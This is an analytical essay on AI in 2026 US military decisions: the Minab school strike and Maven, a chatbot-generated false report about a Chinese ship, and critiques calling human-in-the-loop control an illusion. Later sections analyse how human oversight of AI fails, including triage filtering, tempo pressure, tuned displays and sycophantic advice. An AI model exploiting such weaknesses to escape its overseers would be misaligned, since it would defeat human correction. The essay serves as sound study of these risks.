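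The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, and officials have since told other news organisations the same. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. Israel says it neither carried out nor vetted the strike, according to Newser.

Reported death tolls differ mostly in the number of adults, while the counts of children are close. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and 7 parents, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. Iranian authorities had earlier told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted. Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times gives two more totals. In June, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) put the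 toll at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. In September, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a Guard naval base. The New York Times found that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families.

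In 2019 an American analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a digital intelligence tool. People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that this tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

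The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Commanders had already seen the effects in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of their target data was 10 or 20 years old.

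When people enter changes by hand, noticing a change and correcting the record are separate jobs. The 2019 analyst noticed the change and may have assumed that someone else would correct the record.

Accounts of the faulty entry differ. Bloomberg's sources describe it as a Guard naval facility, while Newser reports that it was listed as a factory, possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, assumes that the whole compound shared one entry, in which case nobody may ever have classified the school building separately. The factory label, if reported correctly, counts against that assumption, as does The New York Times' report that the agency's "target coding" marked the school building itself as a military target when it reached US Central Command, which ran the American campaign. An outdated entry for a large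 base would be easier to excuse than a wrong label on one building.

Old photographs may not explain the mistake either. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown it. Bloomberg reports that the dividing walls were apparently complete by 2017, and that a 2018 image shows the painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Perhaps the military's images were older than reported, or less detailed. Otherwise, someone looked at a picture of a school and saw a naval facility because the file had led them to expect one.

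### The checks before the strike

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance. It probably came from a list that Central Command has built over decades and whose entries military lawyers scrutinise. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally look over each target again and send anything odd for a closer check with software that compares old and new satellite images. This is common practice, but Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison in Minab.

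Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a nomination, is optional, and nobody has an obvious reason to request it for a building listed as an ordinary Guard facility. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it for Minab. If it did, the one check meant to catch this kind of error failed, perhaps because the vetters consulted the same database.

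The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had a better chance of finding the school. Their reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and had become routine though they were never mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut several of the teams by roughly 90 per cent overall, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the team had been kept out of planning. They couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts. It seems likely to have helped, since someone looking for civilians near a base will probably check more than the military's own records.

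Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who advised the Pentagon on civilian harm until last year, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery. He said a targeter should treat the first images and intelligence as only the start of the work.

### A thousand targets on the first day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total was more than twice the month's daily average of about 430.

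Many of the targets were presumably fixed sites that staff had known about for years and could have checked long before the war, so nobody had to review them at the rate of a thousand a day, or one every 86 seconds. The time pressure came in the last days of February. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to settle the target list, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing it from hours to several minutes. That work included judging how each target served the operation's aims. Staff could have used the time saved to verify the sites, but apparently they did not.

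A longer target list is likely to contain more errors, even when each review is as good as before. Suppose one entry in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, and reviewers never notice. A list of 100 targets then has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such entry. On average, a list of 1,000 will contain two, and 13,000 strikes will include 26.

Nobody outside the military knows the real rate, and the military may not know it either. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that his forces were investigating no reports of civilian casualties apart from those in Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). Two hours after the school strike, a missile had killed 21 people at a gym in Lamerd where a girls' volleyball team was practising. Like the school, the gym was down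 the road from an Iranian military base.

### Did Maven or Claude pick the school?

The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Taken literally, this would make a language model the source of nearly every strike, but "suggested" could also mean that the software retrieved existing targets and put them in order. Albergotti writes that Claude has the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents, though he adds that Maven itself can suggest targets. Amnesty International USA says that the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, admitted not knowing whether or how the company's software was involved.

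Bloomberg's September investigation gives the most specific account. Staff fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and it "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". The wording doesn't specify whether an algorithm or people using Maven recommended it. Either way, the site was already a potential target when staff entered it, so Maven probably didn't nominate it, though it may have moved it up the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school, and cites Cooper as saying that humans kept the final decision.

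Moving the site up the list could still have led to deaths. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* quotes a Washington Post report that the missiles struck as parents were hurrying to take their children home to safety. The building might well have been empty a few days later. But the Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list of priorities, which could explain the timing even if no algorithm was involved.

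### Old data, haste or trust in the software

Every detailed account of the strike mentions the outdated record. Military experts told Albergotti that a site correctly identified as a school would have been removed from the target list. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified.

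The old record explains why a school was on the list, but reviewers are there partly to catch outdated records. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

Haste probably prevented a last careful review of the site, but it can't explain why earlier reviews, done when no war was under way, left the entry wrong. A basic check would also have been quick. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 targets against an online map would take about 83 hours, which eleven people could finish in a working day. Such a check would miss a school that no map labelled, but the maps did label this one.

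The role of trust in the software is harder to determine. Bloomberg's sources say some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, these people made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students, who expected an alert and stopped watching the gauges. Taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current would have been enough to cause the error, even if they didn't believe that Maven was good at choosing targets.

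The evidence for this is thin, however. The officials don't say how many people had this expectation, or whether any of them handled the Minab file. Officials investigating their own department may find it convenient to share the blame with a contractor, and the contractor has an interest in blaming the data. Deference to Maven also probably doesn't explain why reviews in earlier years missed the school, because the Pentagon only recently made the system central to its work. Those reviewers may have deferred to the database entry, which other people had written.

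The failure therefore seems to come mostly from an old record that nobody checked against outside information. Haste and the staff cuts are better supported than deference as reasons nobody checked it in February, though all three may have contributed. Maven may have mattered more by making such a long target list possible. Without it, staff might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left Minab out. Even dolos, who thinks the military made this mistake "the old-fashioned way", accepts that Maven and Claude may have helped make the rush to a thousand targets possible.

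### The investigation and the changes to Maven

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. The investigation went to Central Command for review in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

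Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The next day, UN investigators reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in Minab. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

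In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect, because the Pentagon was still calling the investigation ongoing even though officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

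Democrats then won control of Congress. Representative Adam Smith, who is expected to lead the committee next year, promised oversight of the war, according to The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic.

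Palantir changed Maven without waiting for the report. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for anything that would disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions have already caught some anomalies. We can't judge how well they work without knowing how many errors they missed or how many of their warnings were false.

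Albergotti argued in March that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. That depends on which information it receives. The 2019 remark was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, so software that compared only linked records might have found no inconsistency. Software that also searched public maps, as some targeting experts have proposed, would probably have found the school. If the new functions work well, staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence will be more justified in expecting that, which gives them less reason to check for themselves.

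## What happens when AI produces the intelligence that officials act on?

The mistake about the school in Minab sat for years in a database that people updated by hand. In the same war, American forces nearly acted on a mistake that came from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. No one noticed the error until forces were preparing to board the ship.

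An approver in a targeting cell at least knows that software produced the list, but the officers who planned the boarding apparently thought they were reading an ordinary analyst's report.

### The Chinese ship

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found the error and stopped.

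All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The article attributes the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one person, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to different people.

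The remark about a war is an opinion, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there isn't enough public evidence to test it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the safer prediction that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. In a precedent from 1993, the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China protested angrily, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

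CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying in 2026, which makes it hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Some industrial goods, such as certain pumps and valves, have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and a human analyst might also have misread an entry for one of those. Inventing an item that wasn't in the manifest would be a much worse mistake. The ship's name, the exact date and the AI model are also unknown. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official said the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

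According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is also unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, and whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the cargo.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to let inspectors general investigate this incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more than he can publish, but the senators cited only public reports, so their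 letter adds no new evidence.

In China, the state-run Global Times published academics' reactions. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) cites Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before checking.

### A familiar document

Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that a machine wrote the answer, but the next person to read it may not. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of laundering of authority, because a reader who would be wary of a chatbot's answer is less wary of a standard report that came through an analyst. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* likewise describes the report's format as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

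The officials didn't know they were relying on automation, so their mistake wasn't automation bias in the usual sense, and any caution they had about machine advice was useless. The analyst may well have shown that bias. The Israeli personnel who were more reluctant to approve strikes based on AI information would have had no reason for that extra reluctance if nobody had told them where the information came from. The West Point cadets, who cared more about how well tested an adviser was, couldn't have taken that into account either.

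A perfectly rational reader can make the same mistake. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 on some route carries nuclear components. A chatbot and a careful analyst would each recognise 95 per cent of those ships. But the chatbot also accuses 2 per cent of the innocent ones, while the analyst accuses only one innocent ship in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, if f is the share of innocent ships accused, the chance that an accused ship is guilty is

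0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × f)

This comes to 4.5 per cent for the chatbot and 66 per cent for the analyst. An official who mistakes the chatbot's finding for the analyst's will be about fourteen times as confident as they should be, even though their reasoning is otherwise correct. A 4.5 per cent chance is a good reason to investigate the ship further, but not to send armed people aboard.

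The official's assumption does little harm if the analyst checks the chatbot's finding as carefully as they would check their own. The danger is an unchecked answer in a format that implies someone checked it. Using AI for the write-up may have made this worse, because an analyst who writes the report has to go back to the manifest for the details and might notice that it doesn't support the conclusion. That is speculation about this analyst, but people often discover they were wrong when they write something up.

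Humans took part at every stage, as Chip.pl points out, and a human caught the error, so in that sense the safeguard worked. But a claim that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear weapons parts is alarming, and people about to board the ship have a strong reason to check it again. They might never recheck a false statement about which warehouse a militia uses. As with Petrov, we can't tell from one near miss how often such errors go unnoticed. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

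### What the rules for analysts require

American intelligence agencies already have rules for how an analyst should show where a judgment comes from. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007, after the false assessments of Iraq's weapons, sets standards for analytic work. Among other things, analysts have to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
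- express and explain uncertainty
- separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments
- consider alternative explanations.

The directive also links words to probabilities. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 and "likely" means 55 to 80. On that scale, the official in the invented example would think the ship was "likely" to be carrying nuclear components when the accurate phrase was "almost no chance".

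The directive governs finished analysis, and it is unclear whether the report on the ship counted as that, but its standards help show what could have gone wrong. Using a chatbot to interpret a manifest is presumably a method, so an analyst who followed the directive would have described it. The requirement to separate intelligence from judgment matters more. Suppose the report cited the manifest and an intercepted message, and both were real. The citations would be accurate, but the identification of the cargo would have come from the chatbot and appear in neither document. A reader might think the two sources confirmed each other, and would have to open both to discover that the identification was a guess.

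The duty to consider alternatives might have helped most. An analyst who asks what else the cargo could be has to compare the nuclear explanation with an innocent one, and can do so without knowing how the chatbot works.

These standards are harder to rely on when a language model writes the report. An analyst used to need some effort to write a paragraph that graded its sources and gave a confidence level, so the paragraph was modest evidence that the analyst had thought about the sources. A language model can produce the same paragraph in seconds. If "moderate confidence" appears only because reports usually contain that phrase, the reader learns nothing from it about the evidence.

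The senators want a stricter standard than Directive 203. They wrote that strong tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could guarantee that, any more than it could guarantee reports without human errors, and an analyst who took the standard literally would have to stop using AI. A more useful standard would require reports written with AI to contain fewer errors, or at least fewer serious ones, than reports written without it.

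Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Directive 203 tells analysts what a good report contains, but not how to check a chatbot's interpretation of a manifest.

### Analysts working with AI

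Intelligence agencies have good reason to want these tools, since AI can find things that people miss. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley contractor that used AI to study unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and got results that far exceeded those of humans alone.

AI use has also spread quickly. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth released a strategy to put AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts presumably had nothing to do with intelligence. But if even one prompt in a million put a false claim into an official report, there would already be at least twenty such claims.

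The best test of a tool for analysts is how well the analyst and the tool do together. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don’t Know*, a monograph from the National Intelligence University, argues that agencies should measure this as well as the tool's own accuracy. Another invented example shows why. If an analyst can accept or correct a chatbot's answers, and every correction of a wrong answer is right, the pair's error rate is

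(chatbot wrong × analyst accepts wrong answer) + (chatbot right × analyst rejects right answer)

Suppose the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, and an analyst accepts 80 per cent of its wrong answers, about the rate in the Wharton chatbot experiments, and rejects 5 per cent of its right ones. Together they would be wrong 12.5 per cent of the time (8 per cent from accepting wrong answers and 4.5 per cent from rejecting right ones), compared with 10 per cent for the chatbot alone. This analyst makes the results worse despite catching a fifth of the chatbot's mistakes. An analyst who accepts 30 per cent of the wrong answers and rejects 2 per cent of the right ones would bring the error rate down to 4.8 per cent. Testing the chatbot alone would not reveal this difference, because the chatbot is the same in both cases.

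Hood, who worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, ran two sets of experiments on people who received recommendations from AI. In the first, self-described non-experts were significantly more likely to accept a recommendation when the AI changed its presentation each time. A survey afterwards suggested that they had consciously chosen to rely on the AI. This result suggests that an unfamiliar display may not make people more careful.

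The second set tested experienced professionals and varied how much the AI explained its recommendations. The professionals were more accurate when the AI explained more, but they engaged with it reluctantly. They also said they relied more on the better-explained advice, but they didn't. An agency that asks its analysts how much they depend on AI may therefore get the wrong answer even if the analysts are honest.

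Hood also let professionals choose how much explanation they received. They did better when they had the choice, whichever level they chose, and disliked the AI less. Hood concludes that the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation. Perhaps people pay more attention to the output of a tool they have adjusted, which would fit Hood's finding that professionals were more engaged in the task when they had the choice.

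Hood did this work during a fellowship in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use, and studied recommendations that a person accepts or rejects. The analyst in the ship case had a harder job, because a chatbot that fuses several kinds of intelligence into a conclusion gives the analyst more to check, and checking it all may take longer than doing the analysis from scratch. Hood's results are a good reason to test analysts and chatbots together, but we can't use them to predict the outcome.

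Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. They may be right, since an analyst who has read manifests for twenty years has more to compare an answer with. Hood's finding about self-described non-experts partly fits this explanation. But West Point cadets with an average age of 22 accepted wrong AI advice less often than civilians of similar age, and older officials have long complained about younger ones. Pressure to produce is a more convincing explanation, because it affects analysts of all ages. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce and share information faster. If managers expect twice as many reports because analysts have a chatbot, the analysts will have less time to check each one.

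### Advice to leaders on whether to use force

If American troops had boarded the ship and China had responded with force, one analyst's report could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argued in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) that researchers had largely neglected AI's influence on whether states use force at all, compared with its role on the battlefield. They expected that influence to grow through both automated self-defence and systems that advise leaders.

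Erskine and Miller have four main concerns. Machines could displace human judgment, which might lead to unintended escalation. Leaders could accept a system's output without question and gradually stop using their own expertise. The algorithms are hard to inspect, which could undermine the legitimacy of a decision to go to war. And AI could change how governments and armed forces are organised, including their chains of command.

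The ship case suggests that deference to AI is closely connected to how work is organised. An analyst would probably ask the chatbot about the cargo, a second analyst would cite the resulting report in a broader assessment, and an adviser would condense that assessment into two sentences for the president. The president, who is unlikely to ask a chatbot whether to board a ship, could be deeply suspicious of AI and still act on the chatbot's conclusion. Each summary also makes people less likely to check the manifest again. Legislators who later ask why the country went to war might get the two sentences, and perhaps the report, but not a reliable account of how the chatbot reached its conclusion.

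AI could also strengthen groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the way members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Advisers who consult the same model may agree because it gave them the same answer, even if none of them is suppressing doubts. Suppose five advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right 94 per cent of the time, and all five will be wrong only once in 3,125 cases. If all five instead repeat the answer of one model that is right 80 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong in one case out of five. When all five agree, the leader has no easy way to tell whether they reached their answers independently.

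The effect would be smaller among real advisers than in the example. They already share briefings and assumptions, so they were never fully independent, and they wouldn't all copy a model word for word. But the effect would probably be worst when advisers most need help, in a fast crisis over a subject that none of them knows well. A sycophantic chatbot would add to the problem if the leader already favoured an attack.

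The same tools could make groupthink less likely. A junior adviser may not tell a president that a plan is bad for fear of hurting their career, but a chatbot can write the case against the plan in a minute without that fear getting in the way. Staff could also use it to look for options that nobody in the room has mentioned, or to work out how an adversary might interpret each option. Using several different models could restore some of the lost independence. These benefits depend on someone asking for objections and on the leader being willing to hear them.

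A wider set of options can protect against a false report even if nobody doubts it. American forces could have followed the Chinese ship, or asked China to agree to an inspection in port, as eventually happened with the *Yinhe*. An inspection would have exposed the mistake without a fight. There was probably time to arrange one, since a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 360 nautical miles a day. Even a chatbot that had got the cargo wrong might well have suggested an inspection if someone had asked it for alternatives. But a longer list doesn't protect the leader if every option is a different way to seize the ship, because they all depend on the same mistake.

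## Why do critics call human control a reassuring illusion?

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, sees the incident with the Chinese ship as a failure of human oversight, even though a human caught the mistake before anyone boarded. He writes that nearly everyone wants a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, and that they imagine someone like Petrov. In the ship case, humans were making the decisions and still nearly acted on a chatbot's error.

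The charge is that a human approval step comforts the public and the institution while doing little to decide or check the outcome. People who make it want very different things. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, points to the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans. But Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, conclude in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024) that machines will probably end up making lethal decisions by themselves, and that this might even be more humane. Critics this far apart can all call human control an illusion because the phrase covers at least four claims:

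- psychological: the approver defers to the machine
- epistemic: the approver can't know what the system is optimising for
- structural: speed and filtering settle the outcome before the approver sees anything
- political: the approval step makes the system acceptable to the public and the institution.

### Twenty-five years of variants

It is unclear who coined the phrase "reassuring illusion of human control", but the idea is much older than current AI systems. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) wrote about humans losing their place in military decisions. The Dish's *The Robots Are Coming* (2009) quotes his prediction that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct. In 2018, former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig warned that a decision probably reaches the human operator too late, according to Breaking Defense's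 *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018).

The language of false comfort came from several writers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, wrote of a "false sense of security". Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, warned of "pretend human control", and Hill and Gerras used "illusion of human control" in 2024. In April 2026 the neuroscientist Uri Maoz put the word "illusion" in the title of an essay for MIT Technology Review. Developments Today's *A debate moving from theory to policy* summarised him as objecting to the "reassuring language" of keeping humans in the loop. That comes close to the full phrase "reassuring illusion", though other critics had already made the same charge.

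### The unused veto

The psychological claim is true if approvers accept wrong advice when the evidence in front of them should have led them to reject it. The best test is to plant errors among real nominations and count how many the approvers accept. Short experiments on cadets and soldiers have given the claim little support, though they can't show what happens after months of routine use. Hill and Gerras cite the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target as an example of excessive deference, but he may have been doing what his superiors wanted.

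P. W. Singer's Brookings essay *In the Loop* makes a related criticism of earlier automated weapons. In two incidents, the humans in the loop could only veto the computer's decisions, and they were unwilling to overrule a machine whose judgment they thought was quicker and better than their own.

The usual reply, which is plausible when human staff propose the targets, is that a power to refuse matters even if people seldom use it. Staff who know that their commander rejects badly sourced targets will stop sending them, so a commander who rejects almost nothing may still have improved the list. Software doesn't adjust to likely refusals unless its developers build that in. The philosopher Davidovic describes how developers may do the reverse.

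Developers test these systems with trained operators. If the two perform badly together, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept the right answer. Davidovic imagines a program that recognises targets better than people do, but that testers distrust whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the testers then correctly rely on the program. The testers and the program are now more accurate together, but partly because the developers arranged the screen so that the operator would agree. If the object in a later attack is a real school bus, the operator may not see it.

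A rarely used veto is therefore still worth having, provided the approver can see things that the software hasn't taken into account.

### What is the system looking for?

Maoz (2026) argues in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War* that we don't understand AI's inner workings and so are "effectively flying blind". He describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its human overseer can understand before an attack. He wants more research into how models reach their outputs, some of it borrowing methods from the study of human intentions.

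People safely use many machines they don't understand, so a system's opacity makes human control an illusion only if the approver's ignorance causes mistakes that no one could have predicted from the system's record.

A published reply to Maoz, *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, denies that approvers need to understand the mechanism. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk strike doesn't have to understand the missile's guidance algorithm. She has to know what the weapon can do and how it fails. The reply proposes testing each part of a targeting system separately, publishing its error rates, and using it only if it does better than the human process it replaces. It also points out that human chains of decision are opaque, because a commander may see only a slide that reduces hours of confusion to bullet points. (The reply assumes that a model helped to select the school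 in Minab, which is not established, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

I would accept most of this for a missile, but error rates are harder to rely on when the surroundings change. Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings, 20 of which hold weapons. A program has learned to flag buildings with trucks outside at night, although its users don't know this. It flags 18 of the 20 weapons stores and 20 ordinary buildings, so 47 per cent of its flags are right. The next town is similar but has a night market, so trucks stand outside 200 ordinary buildings. The program again flags 18 weapons stores, but now only 8 per cent of its flags are right. An approver who knew the program relied on trucks would see the problem as soon as they saw the market, but one who knew only the published figure would expect nearly half the flags to be right.

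The reply does include a call for tests under the conditions in which the system will be used. Such tests would reveal the problem with the night market if the testers had thought of it, but wars produce conditions that nobody tested, and enemies create some of them on purpose. An experiment could measure how much it helps approvers to understand the program by giving one group its error rate and another group the error rate plus a description of what the program responds to, then moving both groups to an unfamiliar town.

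Understanding how a target was chosen also matters after a mistake. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that reviewers of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators can learn less when nobody can follow how an AI system nominated a target. People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, so the difference is one of degree, but it weakens the argument that human decision-making is just as opaque.

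### Options that never reach the approver

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a problem that remains even if the approver is alert and understands the system. AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people give too little weight to alternatives they can see, because the triage trap keeps the alternatives from being seen at all.

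If the approver can choose only from the list, then

chance of choosing the best option = chance that it is on the list × chance that the approver picks it if it is there

If the filter keeps the best option 60 per cent of the time, and a good approver picks it 95 per cent of the time when it is there, the approver will choose it in 57 per cent of cases. A perfect approver would raise that only to 60 per cent, while a filter that kept the best option 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 85.5 per cent with the same approver. These figures are invented, but they show why experiments on approvers can't settle the structural claim. The evidence would have to come from the discarded options. An armed force could have a separate team review a sample of them by hand to see how many good ones the system dropped and whether the approver had any practical way to get them back.

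Talbert's own evidence is weaker than that. In a training exercise, he played for the enemy side, whose AI was watching a hotel's cameras for one person. When the person left by a side exit with their head lowered and a simple disguise, the system moved that camera's feed below others with higher-confidence matches. Later, a different sensor suggested that the person had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. Talbert offers this only as an illustration. It also shows that a human can recover what the system ranked too low if something prompts them to look.

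Hill and Gerras are more concerned with tempo. They compare the approver to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates as they pass on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides the ones she misses in her hat and blouse. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Approvers who can't keep up, they argue, will start approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without the required scrutiny, or changing the system's settings without permission, for example to make it show them less information or handle more decisions by itself. On paper, a human still approves everything, and the approvers' superiors may conclude that the system is working.

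This argument assumes that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. That is true when missiles are approaching, but attackers who choose when to strike can add approvers or start the reviews earlier, as they could have in Gaza and Iran. Hill and Gerras's argument is stronger for the kind of war they describe, between large numbers of autonomous weapons. More approvers might not help there, because each delayed decision makes the next one more out of date.

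Defenders of human control can also answer that the important choices come earlier, when commanders set the rules and thresholds. Davidovic gives the example of AEGIS, whose commander chooses in advance which kinds of threat the system may handle by itself and which need approval. She sees no great moral difference between choosing one target and defining a set of targets in an area, if the information is equally good. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* also places human judgment in the design of the system, and proposes that operators, instead of approving each target, watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

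I think this is a good answer to the claim that humans aren't in control, but it concedes that the approver isn't. If someone effectively decided the outcome by setting a threshold last month, the institution should name that person when asked who decided. Even then, the commander who sets the threshold needs to know what it will exclude, or they will have made the choice without knowing what it was.

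### Who is reassured?

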